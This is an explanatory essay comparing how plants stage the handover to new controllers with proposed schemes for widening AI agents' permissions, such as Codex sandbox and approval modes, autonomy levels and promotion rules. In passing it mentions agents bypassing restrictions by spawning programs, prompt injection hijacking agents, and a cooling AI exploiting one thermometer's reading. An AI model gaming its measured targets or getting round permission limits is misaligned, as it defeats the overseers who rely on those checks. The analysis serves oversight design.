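# Staged rollout in process control and its lessons for giving AI agents autonomy

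## What is being handed over, in a plant and to an AI agent?

Process control is the branch of engineering that keeps chemical plants, refineries, power stations and similar installations at the temperatures, pressures, flows and compositions they need. Automatic controllers do most of this work, reading instruments, computing corrections and moving valves around the clock while a small crew of operators watches from a control room. When a company wants a more capable controller to take over part of the work, engineers rarely give it full authority immediately, because a bad controller can spoil product, damage equipment or hurt people. They first run it against a simulation, then let it recommend moves to the operators, and then let it act within narrow limits, with the old controls ready to take over.

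Developers of AI agents face a similar decision. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a shell (the text interface for running commands on a computer), a browser or a payment service. Developers must decide which tools the agent may use and how often a person must check its work, and several proposals would relax these restrictions in stages, roughly as a plant does. A plant hands over rather little, however, and this partly determines whether it is a good model for AI agents.

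### The layers of control on a distillation column

A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. Vapour rises through a stack of trays while liquid runs down across them, and the more volatile component gathers at the top. A water-cooled condenser at the top turns the vapour back into liquid. Part of this liquid leaves as product, and the rest, called reflux, returns to the column. A steam-heated reboiler at the bottom boils some of the liquid back into vapour. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulates a small plant with a ten-tray column that separates acetone from isopropanol. In steady operation, the top stream is about 94% acetone and the bottom stream about 4%. Vyas and Mercangöz altered the chemistry of the reactor that feeds the column, but the simulated plant has the layers of control that a real one would have.

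The lowest layer consists of sensors and valves. Above it is base-layer control, a set of simple feedback loops, most of which use one measurement to adjust one valve. The value a loop is meant to hold is its setpoint. According to the 2023 guide to the security of industrial control equipment from NIST, the US standards institute, a sensor sends a measurement to a controller, which computes a command from the measurement and the setpoint, and an actuator such as a valve carries out the command.

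In Vyas and Mercangöz's model, a controller keeps the pressure at the top of the column near its setpoint of 1.0 bar. The pressure changes at the rate $dP/dt = (V - F)/C$, where $V$ is the vapour arriving at the condenser, $F$ is the vapour that condenses, and $C$ is a constant for how much vapour the space can absorb. If the pressure drifts up to 1.05 bar, the controller opens the cooling-water valve, $F$ rises above $V$, the pressure falls, and the next reading shows how much error remains. The controller bases the size of its correction on the present error and the error that has built up over time, which engineers call PI (proportional-integral) control. (A PID controller also takes account of how fast the error is changing.) The simulated plant has eight such control loops.

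This is a closed loop, in which the controller acts directly on the plant and receives the effects as its next inputs. In a large plant the loops run on a distributed control system (DCS), a network of local controllers under common supervision. *MPC*, a survey of industrial practice (Darby, Harmse and Nikolaou, 2009), gives the DCS's sampling interval as under a second to several seconds.

Single loops work poorly when the variables affect one another. More steam at the bottom changes the composition at the top, the top loop responds with more reflux, and that upsets the bottom. Plants therefore often add a supervisory controller to coordinate the loops, and the standard choice for harder cases is model predictive control (MPC). An MPC program contains a mathematical model of the plant, which engineers usually fit to data from a dedicated test. Every 30 seconds to 2 minutes, the program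 takes fresh measurements, predicts where the plant is heading, computes the sequence of moves that would bring it closest to target within stated limits, and makes only the first move. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026), MPC accumulated a composition error of 0.122 over five scenarios on a standard simulated column, compared with 0.836 for carefully tuned single loops.

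In most cases MPC moves setpoints and leaves the valves to the DCS. Darby and colleagues give an example with two columns, in which the MPC has seven manipulated variables, the quantities it can change directly. Six are setpoints of existing loops for reflux flow, temperature, pressure and feed flow. The seventh is a valve position, and they bypass the pressure loop there only because the valve is so often fully open that the loop has no room to adjust it. Earlier practitioners often removed the temperature loops and had the MPC adjust the flows itself, which simplified the models. Darby and colleagues think those engineers overlooked that a loop sampling every second or so will deal with a disturbance well before the MPC's next calculation.

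The operator supervises the MPC, watches its behaviour on screens, and sets the upper and lower limits of each variable it may move. *Model Predictive Control in Industry* (Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a paper machine with two steam pressures to adjust and two moisture readings to hold. When one steam pressure reaches its limit, the MPC lets the first moisture reading fall below target to bring the second closer to its own. This trade-off is correct, but it looks like a malfunction to an operator who has spent years with single loops. That operator may switch the MPC off, possibly for the rest of the shift, or may leave everything to it and blame it for whatever goes wrong. Darby and colleagues describe a third reaction, called "pinching", in which the operator sets the limits so close together that the controller can hardly move the variables.

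Operators also handle what the automation has no rule for, such as starting the spare when a pump fails or reducing throughput when a heat exchanger is fouling. Vyas and Mercangöz ran twenty fault scenarios on their plant with nobody intervening, and eighteen ended in a plant stop, even though all the loops and protections were in place.

Those protections form a separate layer. An alarm alerts the operator that a variable has left its normal range. An interlock automatically shuts down equipment or blocks an action when a measurement crosses a limit, regardless of the controller's commands. The most formal version is the safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic and valves and is used only to bring the plant to a safe state. NIST notes that plants often keep this system independent of the ordinary control system so that a failure in one does not disable the other, though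 some newer designs let the two communicate. The simulated plant has 22 alarms and 11 independent safety functions.

A partial loss of condenser cooling shows how the layers work together. The pressure loop opens the water valve fully, but the pressure keeps rising and an alarm sounds. The operator can try cutting the steam or the feed, and if that comes too late, the safety system shuts down the plant. Sometimes the operator has no good option. In four scenarios with lost condenser cooling, Vyas and Mercangöz found that none of the single operator-level actions they evaluated would have rescued the run.

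A company that commissions an MPC hands over the right to adjust a handful of setpoints about once a minute, within limits that an operator can tighten at any time. The loops underneath and the interlocks keep working. If the MPC fails or an operator switches it off, the DCS can revert to a "fall-back" arrangement of loops that engineers designed for that purpose.

### The order of a rollout

A cautious rollout runs in this order:

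1. Simulation: the controller runs against a model of the plant.
2. Shadow mode: it reads live data and computes actions that nobody carries out.
3. Advisory mode: it recommends actions, and a person decides whether to carry them out.
4. Closed loop within narrow limits: its actions go straight to the plant, in small steps over a small range.
5. Wider limits: engineers extend the range as experience accumulates.

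In practice, projects follow the list loosely. The typical project that Darby and colleagues describe goes from plant tests to modelling and simulation, then to commissioning, when engineers switch the controller on, watch it and adjust its tuning. It has no separate shadow or advisory stage. Something like advisory mode exists one level up, where the plant's planners set production targets that usually go to an operator rather than straight into the MPC.

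### The parts of an AI agent

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent as a compound software system that includes one or more AI models and takes actions within an environment. The system is compound because a language model by itself only produces text, and other software must turn that text into actions. That software sends the model the task and a record of everything that has happened so far. The model returns text that names a tool and its inputs, such as a shell command. The software checks the request against its settings, runs the command, adds the output to the record, and repeats the cycle. In control terms, this is a closed loop, with tool outputs in place of sensor readings and tool calls in place of valve movements.

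The settings here are the agent's permissions. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a manual page for its coding agent Codex, gives the defaults for when Codex runs on the user's own computer. Codex can edit files in the project folder, except those in the subfolder that holds the project's version history, and it cannot reach the network. The computer's operating system enforces these limits, and OpenAI says that any program Codex launches inherits them. Otherwise, an agent could get round a restriction by writing a program to do the forbidden thing.

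The handover to an agent also includes credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens it uses to identify itself to other systems. These can matter more than its tools, because the same database query may return one customer's record or every customer's, depending on the account used to run it. In the cloud version of Codex, the user's secrets are available while the software sets up the working environment, and OpenAI removes them before the agent starts.

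Finally, there is whoever set the task, usually a person. But Feng and colleagues define a "user" as any entity that issues the initial request, including another AI. For example, a chatbot that passes a medical question to a specialist agent is that agent's user. There may be several such requests between an agent and the nearest human.

Researchers have also put language models into the plant hierarchy. In Rosenthal's simulation, a language model proposes target compositions for the top and bottom of the column every five minutes. A limiter restricts how fast the targets may change and an MPC carries them out, so the language model never controls a valve directly. This arrangement was better than MPC alone at reaching new targets when the column was far from its usual operating point, but about ten times worse at holding steady against disturbances. Vyas and Mercangöz gave their agents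 the operator's job, above the basic loops and with no way to bypass the interlocks. When some check was applied to each proposal before execution, agents built on three of the four language models they tried cut the eighteen plant stops to between five and eight. Each result comes from a simulation of a single process, so the figures should not be given much weight.

The arrangement is more instructive than the scores. Rosenthal's two numbers and a rate limit create a very small action space (the set of all actions a controller or agent can choose from). An agent with a shell can write any command, and there is usually no control loop underneath it to hold a file system or a bank balance at a setpoint.

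### Authority and autonomy

Authority is the set of actions that a controller or agent may take. Autonomy is how far it acts without a person deciding or approving each action. The two can vary separately. An agent that may delete any file on a company's servers, but only after someone approves each deletion, has a lot of authority and very little autonomy. Feng and colleagues describe the opposite case, an agent that runs unattended in the background with a calculator as its only tool. Instead of authority, they use the term "agency", which is close in meaning but concerns what an agent has the tools to do more than what anyone permits. They argue that autonomy is the developer's choice and does not follow automatically from capability. A developer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every step.

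Plant operators also distinguish authority from autonomy, using different terms. When they pinch an MPC, they narrow the range in which it can act. This reduces its authority but not its autonomy, because it still acts by itself within that range. Moving it back to advisory mode reduces its autonomy but leaves its authority unchanged.

Codex has a separate setting for each. Its "sandbox mode" fixes what the agent can technically do, and its "approval policy" fixes when it must stop and ask. Among the combinations that OpenAI lists are these:

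| Combination | What Codex can do unasked | What needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only, never asks | Read files | Nothing; all else is unavailable |
| Read-only, asks on request | Read files | Edits, commands, network access |
| Project folder, asks on request (the usual preset) | Read, edit and run commands in the folder | Edits outside the folder, network access |
| Full access, no approvals | Anything, with no sandbox | Nothing |

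The agents in the top and bottom rows have the same autonomy, since neither needs approval to act. One can only read, while the other can do whatever its user's account allows. OpenAI advises against the second arrangement. One therefore needs to know a "fully autonomous" agent's authority to judge how much harm it could do.

When a user approves a Codex request to act outside the sandbox, the agent's authority grows by one action. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says users can approve an action once or approve that type of action. The second choice is in effect a small promotion, which one person makes with one click. OpenAI also lets customers route approval requests to a second AI agent, which can approve low-risk actions and refuses those it rates as critical. The number of checks stays the same, but the agent gains autonomy if autonomy means acting without a person's decision. Codex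 always requires approval for a call to an outside tool if the tool's own description marks the call as destructive, so this safeguard depends on accurate labelling.

### Four practices to compare

Plant engineers rely on four practices when they give a controller more authority, and a developer of AI agents could in principle borrow any of them. They extend authority in stages, starting the controller with a few setpoints and a narrow range. They limit the size of each action by capping how far a setpoint may move in one step. They keep the earlier controller available throughout, so that they can always return control to it. And they gather evidence by running the new controller in shadow, where its mistakes don't affect the plant.

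Each of the four practices depends on some fact about plants. For example, a setpoint is a number, so it makes sense to allow half a move, but it is much less obvious what half an email would be. We therefore have to ask what makes each practice work in a plant, and whether that condition still holds for an agent that acts through software, money and messages.

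## How have plants put new controllers in charge?

Companies have installed MPC since about 1980, and many now treat it as a routine engineering project with few formal stages. Reinforcement learning controllers, whose software finds a strategy by trial and error, are much newer, and their developers have mostly moved more cautiously. Three such projects have a public record: a distillation column in Japan, cooling at Google's data centres, and a trial on the cooling plants of a university and a commercial complex.

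### Commissioning a predictive controller

Most of the work on an MPC comes before anyone switches it on. Engineers begin by checking the base-layer loops it will rely on, along with their instruments and valves. Darby and colleagues say this typically turns up valves that stick or are the wrong size, and sensors that are faulty or in the wrong place. Plant staff have to fix these first, because when the MPC signals a small change in flow, a sticking valve may not move at all, or may move late and too far.

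Engineers then run the plant test. They move every variable that the MPC might later adjust, record how the plant responds, and fit the model to these records. The test and the fitting together often take more than half of the project's time. The moves must be large enough to stand out from the plant's ordinary fluctuations (Darby and colleagues want a signal at least six times the noise). This makes the test risky because, as Forbes and colleagues observe, the experiments that produce the best data are also likely to push a process outside its current operating limits. Some plants accept small lapses in production or quality to get a better controller later.

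Harmse (2004), in *Automated closed loop step testing of process units*, patented a way to contain this risk. Before the handover, a controller runs the test itself, with slow tuning and limits tighter than safety requires. It changes one variable at a time while everything stays within the safe range, and if something leaves that range, it moves several variables together to bring the plant back. Engineers can leave the test mostly unsupervised.

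Once engineers have a model, they simulate how the controller will respond when it reaches the limits they expect, and they tune it. Then they connect it to the plant. Watanabe, in *Engineering Technique For Successful Advanced Control Of Plants Using Multi-Variable Controller*, describes this step for the Japanese control-system maker Yokogawa. The controller first runs in standby mode, which is another name for shadow mode. Before it takes control, engineers add a "watchdog" to the DCS, logic that returns control to the ordinary loops if the controller fails. If the controller's moves and predictions look sensible, they switch it to control mode, and its moves take effect. Watanabe expects a good controller to halve the standard deviation of the variables it controls. If it falls short, the model probably differs a good deal from the plant, and in the worst case the engineers must repeat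 the test.

Darby and colleagues estimate that commissioning takes two to three weeks, with 50–70% of the effort going into the models. Engineers replace some models and correct gains (a gain is how far an output finally moves for a given change in an input), so they are still learning how the plant behaves after the controller has begun to act on it. Some of this is unavoidable, because engineers cannot determine from data logged under the old controls how the plant will behave under the new ones.

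Two or three weeks also can't cover every operating condition, because some combinations of limits appear only at certain times of year. A condenser with spare capacity in January may be the plant's bottleneck in August, and a controller started in winter would first reach that limit months after the project officially ended. For this reason, Darby and colleagues regard commissioning as an ongoing effort, even though companies usually book the later work as support and maintenance. They want the operating company to keep someone on staff who can explain to operators why the controller is acting as it is.

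### How wide the first limits should be

Darby and colleagues suggest that companies short of expertise extend authority gradually by installing several small controllers, each in charge of part of the unit, and merging them once people have gained experience and confidence. Forbes and colleagues see another advantage in small controllers, since operators can switch off one and leave the rest running.

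Plants also have to set limits on how far a new controller may move each variable. Darby worries more about limits that are too tight than about ones that are too loose. When McMillan and Weiner asked him in *Model Predictive Control* how plants should set them, he answered that narrow limits reduce the benefits or hide problems with the controller, so plants have tended to let operators change fewer of the limits. If operators cannot narrow a bad controller's limits, they will switch it off, and someone then has to repair it.

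A pinched controller can stay on for months and hardly move anything. The usual statistic, the service factor, doesn't show this because it measures only the share of time the controller is on. *MPC in Statoil* (Strand and Sagli, 2003) reports an average of about 99% for controllers that the Norwegian oil company developed itself. Darby told McMillan and Weiner that many MPCs exceed 90% and that plants need to look further, particularly at how much time the manipulated variables spend at their limits, since a variable stuck at its limit brings no benefit. In any staged rollout, a quiet month within narrow limits may mean that the controller is good or only that it had no room to act.

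Plants also take authority back from controllers. Darby and colleagues find that only some companies consistently do well with MPC. A change to the plant can make part of the model wrong, or a valve in one of the underlying control loops can begin to stick. If nobody corrects the problem, the MPC may end up permanently off. In a survey of Japanese users that Forbes and colleagues cite, 33% called dealing with deteriorating performance a major problem.

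### A learning controller on a butadiene column

The most gradual of these rollouts took place in Yokkaichi, Japan, at a plant that makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. ENEOS Materials runs the plant today, but JSR owned the business when the project with Yokogawa began in August 2020. At one distillation column, operators adjusted two valves about every fifteen minutes to hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, so that the column needed less steam. Plant staff say in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* that they had tried and failed to automate the job with the DCS and with advanced process control, a family of methods that includes MPC. Changes in the weather were part of the difficulty.

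According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, the company looked for a job for its reinforcement learning controller that still needed frequent attention from operators, and where better control would noticeably improve quality and energy use. It did not want to replace automation that worked well.

The team first built a simulator of the plant and trained Yokogawa's reinforcement-learning algorithm on it. Engineers then used past operating data to check whether the control was stable and what the AI did in situations where there had been problems (Yokogawa, 2022). If they found its behaviour hard to explain, or could not see a clear energy benefit, they had it trained further.

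The AI then ran in advisory mode for six months. Operators read its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. This showed how the real column responded, whether the product stayed within specification, and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the instructions. However, it tested the AI and its operators together, because the moves they rejected never reached the valves.

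The AI then controlled the valves for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Rule-based limits restricted what it could do, the plant's alarms and interlocks stayed active, and the companies had planned their response to a malfunction. Operators could stop the AI and return to normal DCS operation. Control Global reports that nobody had to take over manually and that no product failed its specification.

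The operators were less comfortable than this record suggests. One member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI. Even after reading its recommendations for six months, they saw it moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They were evidently told to leave it on, since the run continued without a takeover. These operators could stop the controller themselves but felt they should ask first, and the wish for an unbroken demonstration may have made them more reluctant. Staff say the operators are now comfortable with the AI.

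In April 2022, after a scheduled maintenance shutdown, the plant started a version that Yokogawa had revised using data from the first run. Over the following year it handled a seasonal temperature swing of about 40°C and daily changes in the feed. The companies claim that it used about 40% less steam than manual control. By 2026 it had been in routine use for more than four years, without problems that ENEOS attributed to the model. It operates within 5% of the target level, and the staff are building a new model to reduce this to about 2%. They say they can go straight back to the current model if the new one fails.

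The fallback for the first model was manual control by the operators. No automatic controller had ever done this job satisfactorily, so returning to normal DCS operation meant that operators went back to setting the valves themselves, which works only as long as they remember how.

The companies reported all of these results themselves. Control Global's article covers a talk that an ENEOS manager gave at Yokogawa's user conference, and Yokogawa sponsored the coverage. The 40% figure compares the AI with people who made an adjustment every fifteen minutes and who, according to the plant's staff, cannot operate two valves at once. Neither Control Global nor Yokogawa explains how the companies allowed for differences in weather or production between the periods they compared. The four years of routine use are better evidence, since a plant would be unlikely to keep a controller that long if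 it regularly spoiled the product.

### Cooling Google's data centres

Google also started with an advisory stage. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system in 2016 that recommended cooling settings to data-centre operators. The operators learned from it, for example that spreading the cooling load over more equipment was better. But they complained that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and they asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual step. Google therefore moved to direct control, and by August 2018 the AI was controlling the cooling in several data centres.

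Every five minutes, the system took readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature, and the system chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use among those that met its safety constraints.

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. Two screen each action in advance. The AI estimates its confidence in each action and discards those with low confidence, and both the AI and the data centre's local control system check the chosen action against separate lists of constraints. Two more operate continuously. The software monitors for constraint violations, and the cloud-based AI stays in contact with the equipment on site. The other four govern how control passes from the AI. If the AI violates a constraint, the system automatically switches to a neutral state. The transfer is smooth, so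 the settings do not jump. The older rules and heuristics are available as a backup, and a human operator can override the AI at any time.

Google also kept the AI within a narrow operating range and accepted smaller savings. Gamble and Gao say that Google would expand this range as the technology matured. Over the first nine months of direct control, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% to about 30%, while the number of training examples rose from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million. Google had not yet expanded the range by then, so the gain seems to have come from better decisions within it.

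The percentages compare energy used per unit of cooling with the data centres' own performance before AI control. This comparison cannot separate the AI's contribution from the effects of other changes on site in the meantime. The percentages also cover only cooling, not the electricity the servers use.

### Alternating days with the old controller

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives a fuller technical account of this kind of system. It describes trials that DeepMind and Google ran with Trane, a supplier of building-management systems. The researchers say their core algorithm is similar to the one in Google's data centres. One site was a university, where a single plant cools several campus buildings. The other was a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Both have a chiller plant, in which machines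 called chillers cool the water that circulates through the buildings, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors.

An action in this system consists of twelve settings, including water temperatures, a pump flow, and the number of pumps and cooling towers to run. Every five minutes the software generates up to 100,000 candidate actions. It first applies 59 constraints on the settings themselves, which it can check exactly. It then applies 24 constraints on what the sensors will read afterwards, and for these it has to rely on predictions. Ten neural networks each make one, and the software keeps an action $a$ only if

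$$\mu(a) + \alpha\,\sigma(a) \le u,$$

where $\mu(a)$ is the average of the ten predictions, $\sigma(a)$ is their standard deviation, $u$ is the limit, and $\alpha$ is a safety factor that Luo and colleagues set to 1. Suppose the water supply must not exceed 45°F and the networks predict 44.6°F on average. If their standard deviation is 0.2, the sum is 44.8 and the action survives. If it is 0.6, the sum is 45.2 and the software discards the action. The more the networks disagree, the further the plant must stay from the limit. Of the actions that remain, the software usually takes the one with the lowest predicted energy use, again with a penalty for disagreement. About 5% of the time it tries a promising action that it is less sure of, in order to learn.

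The rule protects the plant only if the networks are roughly right, and at first they were not. Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator, so they started with less than a year of data from the old rule-based controller. Many settings had hardly changed, and the networks learned to ignore the settings. The team then wrote tests based on what engineers know about chiller plants, such as how much energy use should change if a chiller's temperature setpoint moves by half a degree. The average score on these tests became the main criterion for deploying a new model. The team also found that some relationships could be learned only from data the AI generated while controlling the plant, even though they had about ten times as much data from the old controller.

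The team kept some decisions from the AI. A chiller may not switch on and off more than once in two hours, so the AI would have had to predict demand two hours ahead to turn one off safely, compared with only 5 to 15 minutes for most of its other decisions. The team instead used a hand-written rule to set how many chillers ran. They also left the order in which chillers start and stop out of the experiment, because it can change only every few weeks. The AI therefore controlled the settings whose effects would show up soon enough for it to learn from them.

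The AI's constraints needed revision. Facility managers could easily recognise a bad situation, but they had never had to write down every constraint in advance. Sometimes the constraints conflicted and left no permissible action. In other cases, the team noticed that the constraints ruled out actions the AI would otherwise have chosen and the old controller was already taking. The team worked with Trane to relax those constraints. This change was well founded because the plant had already operated that way under the old controller.

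The old controller was in charge by default. The AI could take over only after an operator flipped a switch, and control returned to the old controller automatically if the AI violated a constraint by more than a tolerable amount or failed to produce an action. Either company could also switch the AI off if its recommendations made anyone uneasy. After a manual switch-off, Trane had to flip the switch again before the AI could resume.

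The AI's 45°F limit applied to the reading from a thermometer on the main supply pipe, rather than directly to the water's actual temperature. At times a chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the one on the main pipe. The AI learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main supply reading to 45°F and saved energy. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it was if the main thermometer was accurate. If that thermometer had been reading too low, the same behaviour would have sent out water that was too warm.

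To measure the savings, the team alternated the AI and the old controller day by day for three months at each site. They had tuned the old controller beforehand, which made it harder to beat. They left out the two hours after each changeover, so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's results, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. One site used 9% less energy under the AI, and the other used 13% less. The AI kept to its constraints about as well as the old controller.

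This is much better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, but engineers fixed software during the trial and the model retrained every day, so the result applies to a changing system under close supervision. The savings were also smaller in hot weather and under heavy load, when the equipment ran near full capacity and the AI had few options. Luo and colleagues think the variety of weather in their three months makes the AI more likely to do well all year. They may be right, but a hot site could save less than these figures suggest.

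### What the four cases share

In each case, the company kept its existing way of running the process available and left the existing protections in place. It gave the new controller a limited task with measurable results, such as a liquid level or an energy bill, and the people who had previously done or overseen the work were present to judge the controller.

The stages varied much more. ENEOS used a simulator and six months of advice from the controller. Google's system gave advice from 2016 until direct control began, apparently in the second half of 2017. Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator, so their controller did much of its learning on the real buildings, with a trusted controller ready to take over. An ordinary MPC may spend a short time in standby. The companies seem to have chosen stages based on what they had available and what worried them. They also say little about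 what a controller must do to pass a stage. Watanabe's halved standard deviation and Luo's test scores come closest to a numerical criterion, but neither includes the number of days a controller should run well before it gets wider limits.

The claimed savings are smaller when the comparison is better. They were about 40% against manual operation, about 30% against a site's own past, and 9% and 13% against a well-tuned controller on alternate days. The processes differed, so the choice of comparison may explain only part of the gap, but the last two figures are the most trustworthy.

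The larger problem is that the ENEOS, Google and Trane accounts all come from organisations that built or bought the controller. They cover a small number of sites, and all three describe a success. A company whose rollout failed has less reason to publish. Darby and colleagues and Forbes and colleagues make clear that operators do switch controllers off, sometimes for good, but neither names a plant or traces what went wrong at each stage. The cases show that a staged handover can work, but not how often it fails. They also do not show whether the same controllers would have done just as well with fewer stages, because none of the companies tried it both ways.

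## What has been proposed for widening an AI agent's permissions?

Companies that run industrial plants publish little about what a controller must do before its limits are widened. The rules proposed for AI agents are more explicit, and some are formulas, but almost nobody has reported using them to widen a working agent's permissions.

The proposals are either taxonomies, which name the levels of autonomy an agent might have, or promotion schemes, which set out how an agent moves between levels. Useful points of comparison are what gets promoted (a whole agent, one skill or one type of action), what evidence counts, who authorises the promotion, what triggers a demotion, and whether the new permissions expire.

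### Taxonomies of autonomy

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the role the user keeps. They illustrate all five with the same agent, tools and request for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy.

| Level | User's role | How the report gets written |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans the work, and the agent helps when asked, for example by summarising a study |
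| L2 | Collaborator | They share a plan, and the user might leave the reading to the agent but keep the data analysis |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and asks the user which literature to explore further |
| L4 | Approver | The agent stops only when it needs a password, say, or a sign-off on something consequential |
| L5 | Observer | The agent delivers the report alone, and the user has activity logs and an emergency off-switch |

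Feng and colleagues also propose "autonomy certificates". A third party, such as a government institute or a non-profit, would certify the highest level at which a given agent may run in a given environment. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it behaves at that level and no higher, and the third party would run its own tests. If the developer added a tool or moved the agent to a new environment, the certificate would lapse and the developer would have to apply again. The certificate caps autonomy but has no rule for raising it, such as moving an agent from L3 to L4 after a year of good performance.

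They sketch a test procedure that nobody has yet run. Testers first give the agent tasks with no user present, and if it reaches the pass mark, it is rated L5. Otherwise they add a user who only approves or rejects, then one who also gives advice, and so on until the agent passes. One difficulty is that an agent built to consult its user could still be rated L5 if it carries on when nobody answers and passes the first round.

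Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) work for ExxonMobil, which runs refineries and chemical plants. Their paper, *Separating Capability from Permission*, uses one scale for what an agent can do (C1 to C5) and another for what the company allows it to do (A1 to A5). At A1, a person calls the agent for one small task at a time. At A2, the agent advises and people do everything else. At A3, it carries out whole workflows, but a person must approve its actions unless the company can reverse them or limit the damage. At A4, people set goals and constraints beforehand and do not supervise the steps. At A5, people set only the policy, which Zheng and colleagues nickname "mind off".

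An agent's capability sets the highest autonomy level it can have, so a C4 system can be given A4 at most. Reviewers then ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable, and try a lower level if it isn't. If even A1 is too risky, the system goes back for redesign.

ExxonMobil has applied this to two deployed systems. One finds and repairs gaps in sensor data from drilling. It is capable of C4 but runs at A3, because a bad repair could corrupt data that other systems depend on. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of C3 but may only advise (A2), because there is no independent record to check its conclusions against and nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

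Zheng and colleagues do describe how a company could move to a higher level. It could start the data system at A2, get better at rolling back the system's repairs, gain confidence and then allow A3. But they give no measure of confidence, so their framework is best read as a taxonomy with a procedure for choosing the level.

### Promoting one skill at a time

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives the most precise promotion rule. Weber and Taneja work for the company Pheo, and their agent learns how a particular professional works. The agent has a separate level of autonomy for each skill, so it could answer routine queries alone while a person still checks every contract it drafts.

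Each skill begins at Pre-L0, where the agent watches people work and produces nothing. This is less than a plant's shadow mode, in which the new controller at least computes its moves. After a set number of sessions, a person may authorise L0. There is no test for this step because the agent has produced no output. At L0 the agent writes drafts in isolation and a supervisor reviews all of them. At L1 its outputs can be put to real use, but a person must approve each one before it has any outside effect. At L2 the agent carries out the skill itself under continuous monitoring, and a person intervenes only in exceptional cases.

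Promotion from L0 to L1, and from L1 to L2, depends on how often people had to correct the agent. Weber and Taneja divide a skill's outputs into windows of $N$ consecutive outputs each. For an output $x$, let $c(x) = 1$ if it needed a correction and $0$ if it did not. The correction rate of a window $W$ is then

$$\rho(W) = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{x \in W} c(x),$$

where $|W|$ is the number of outputs in the window. The skill moves up after window $W_t$ only if all of these conditions hold:

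1. Corrections have become rarer: $\rho(W_t) < \rho(W_{t-k})$, where $W_{t-k}$ is the window $k$ places earlier. Weber and Taneja use $k = 3$.
2. Corrections are rare in absolute terms: $\rho(W_t) \le \tau_{\text{corr}}$, where $\tau_{\text{corr}}$ is a fixed cap.
3. If a validated automatic quality scorer $Q$ exists, at least a proportion $p$ of the outputs in the window score $Q(x) \ge \tau$, the mark for acceptable work.
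4. A person has authorised the promotion, which the system records as $H_{\text{auth}} = 1$.

Only $k$ has a stated value, so this example assumes the rest. Suppose the skill is answering customers' billing questions, with windows of 50 answers, a 5% cap on corrections, and a requirement that 90% of answers reach the acceptable mark. At L0, the supervisor corrects 12 answers in the first window, then 9, 5 and 2 in the next three. The correction rate has fallen from 24% to 4%, which is under the cap. If the scorer accepts 47 of the last 50 answers (94%), the skill qualifies, and it moves to L1 once a person agrees. The first promotion takes at least 200 answers, because the fourth window is the first that can be compared with one three places earlier.

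At L1 the supervisor corrects 2 answers in the first window and 1 in each of the next three. Counting only the windows at this level, the correction rate has fallen from 4% to 2%, so the skill can move to L2. But if the first window had also contained just 1 correction, the rate would have stayed at 2% and the skill would have failed the first condition. An agent that made no mistakes would never qualify, because its rate could not fall below zero. Weber and Taneja want the condition to detect real improvement, but it also holds back a skill that was good from the start. Waiving it for skills already well under the cap would probably solve this. Weber and Taneja also don't say whether windows from the previous level count. If they do, the billing skill could reach L2 after only 50 answers at L1, because its first L1 window would be compared with its second L0 window, in which the rate was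 18%.

The system can demote a skill without a human decision. Suppose the limit is 10% of answers corrected, and the company changes its prices without updating the agent's reference material. People then correct 6 of the next 50 answers, the rate reaches 12%, and the system lowers the skill's level. It also lowers the level if an uncertainty score passes its own limit, which happens when incoming questions look too unlike those the agent knows. To regain its level, the skill must pass every condition again and get a new authorisation.

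The correction rate is a weaker signal at L2 than at the lower levels, because people no longer look at every answer and the errors they miss don't raise the rate. Weber and Taneja do address a similar problem with promotion, where the rate also falls if reviewers stop checking carefully. They recommend occasionally planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

### Rules from two companies

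Software companies have published rules of their own. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* is a design pattern from Amazon's cloud business, built out of products that it sells. It promotes whole agents. Over the last 50 actions, software gives the agent a score from 0 to 100, with 25% of the weight on accuracy, 20% each on safety, consistency and compliance, and 15% on efficiency. The score decides the tier:

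| Tier | Score | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0–40 | Read and list only |
| T2 | 41–70 | Write as well, with human approval for high-risk actions |
| T3 | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| T4 | 91–100 | Full access, with an audit afterwards |

Every new agent starts at T1, however well it did in tests. To move up, an agent must keep its score at least 5 points above the bottom of the next tier's range for the whole window, so it needs 76 to enter T3. It moves back down when its score drops to the bottom of its current tier's range. The 5-point gap keeps an agent near a boundary from bouncing between tiers, much as a thermostat avoids switching a heater on and off every few seconds. An agent also drops immediately if its safety score falls below a separate minimum, or if the software detects a prompt injection, which is text an outsider has planted to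 hijack the agent.

When operators reject 30% of an agent's proposed actions, AWS caps the agent's safety score at 70. If the agent scores 100 on everything else, its total is still 94, far above what T3 requires. Only the separate safety minimum could then stop the agent from getting more freedom, and AWS doesn't give a value for that minimum. AWS also doesn't mention a person approving promotions.

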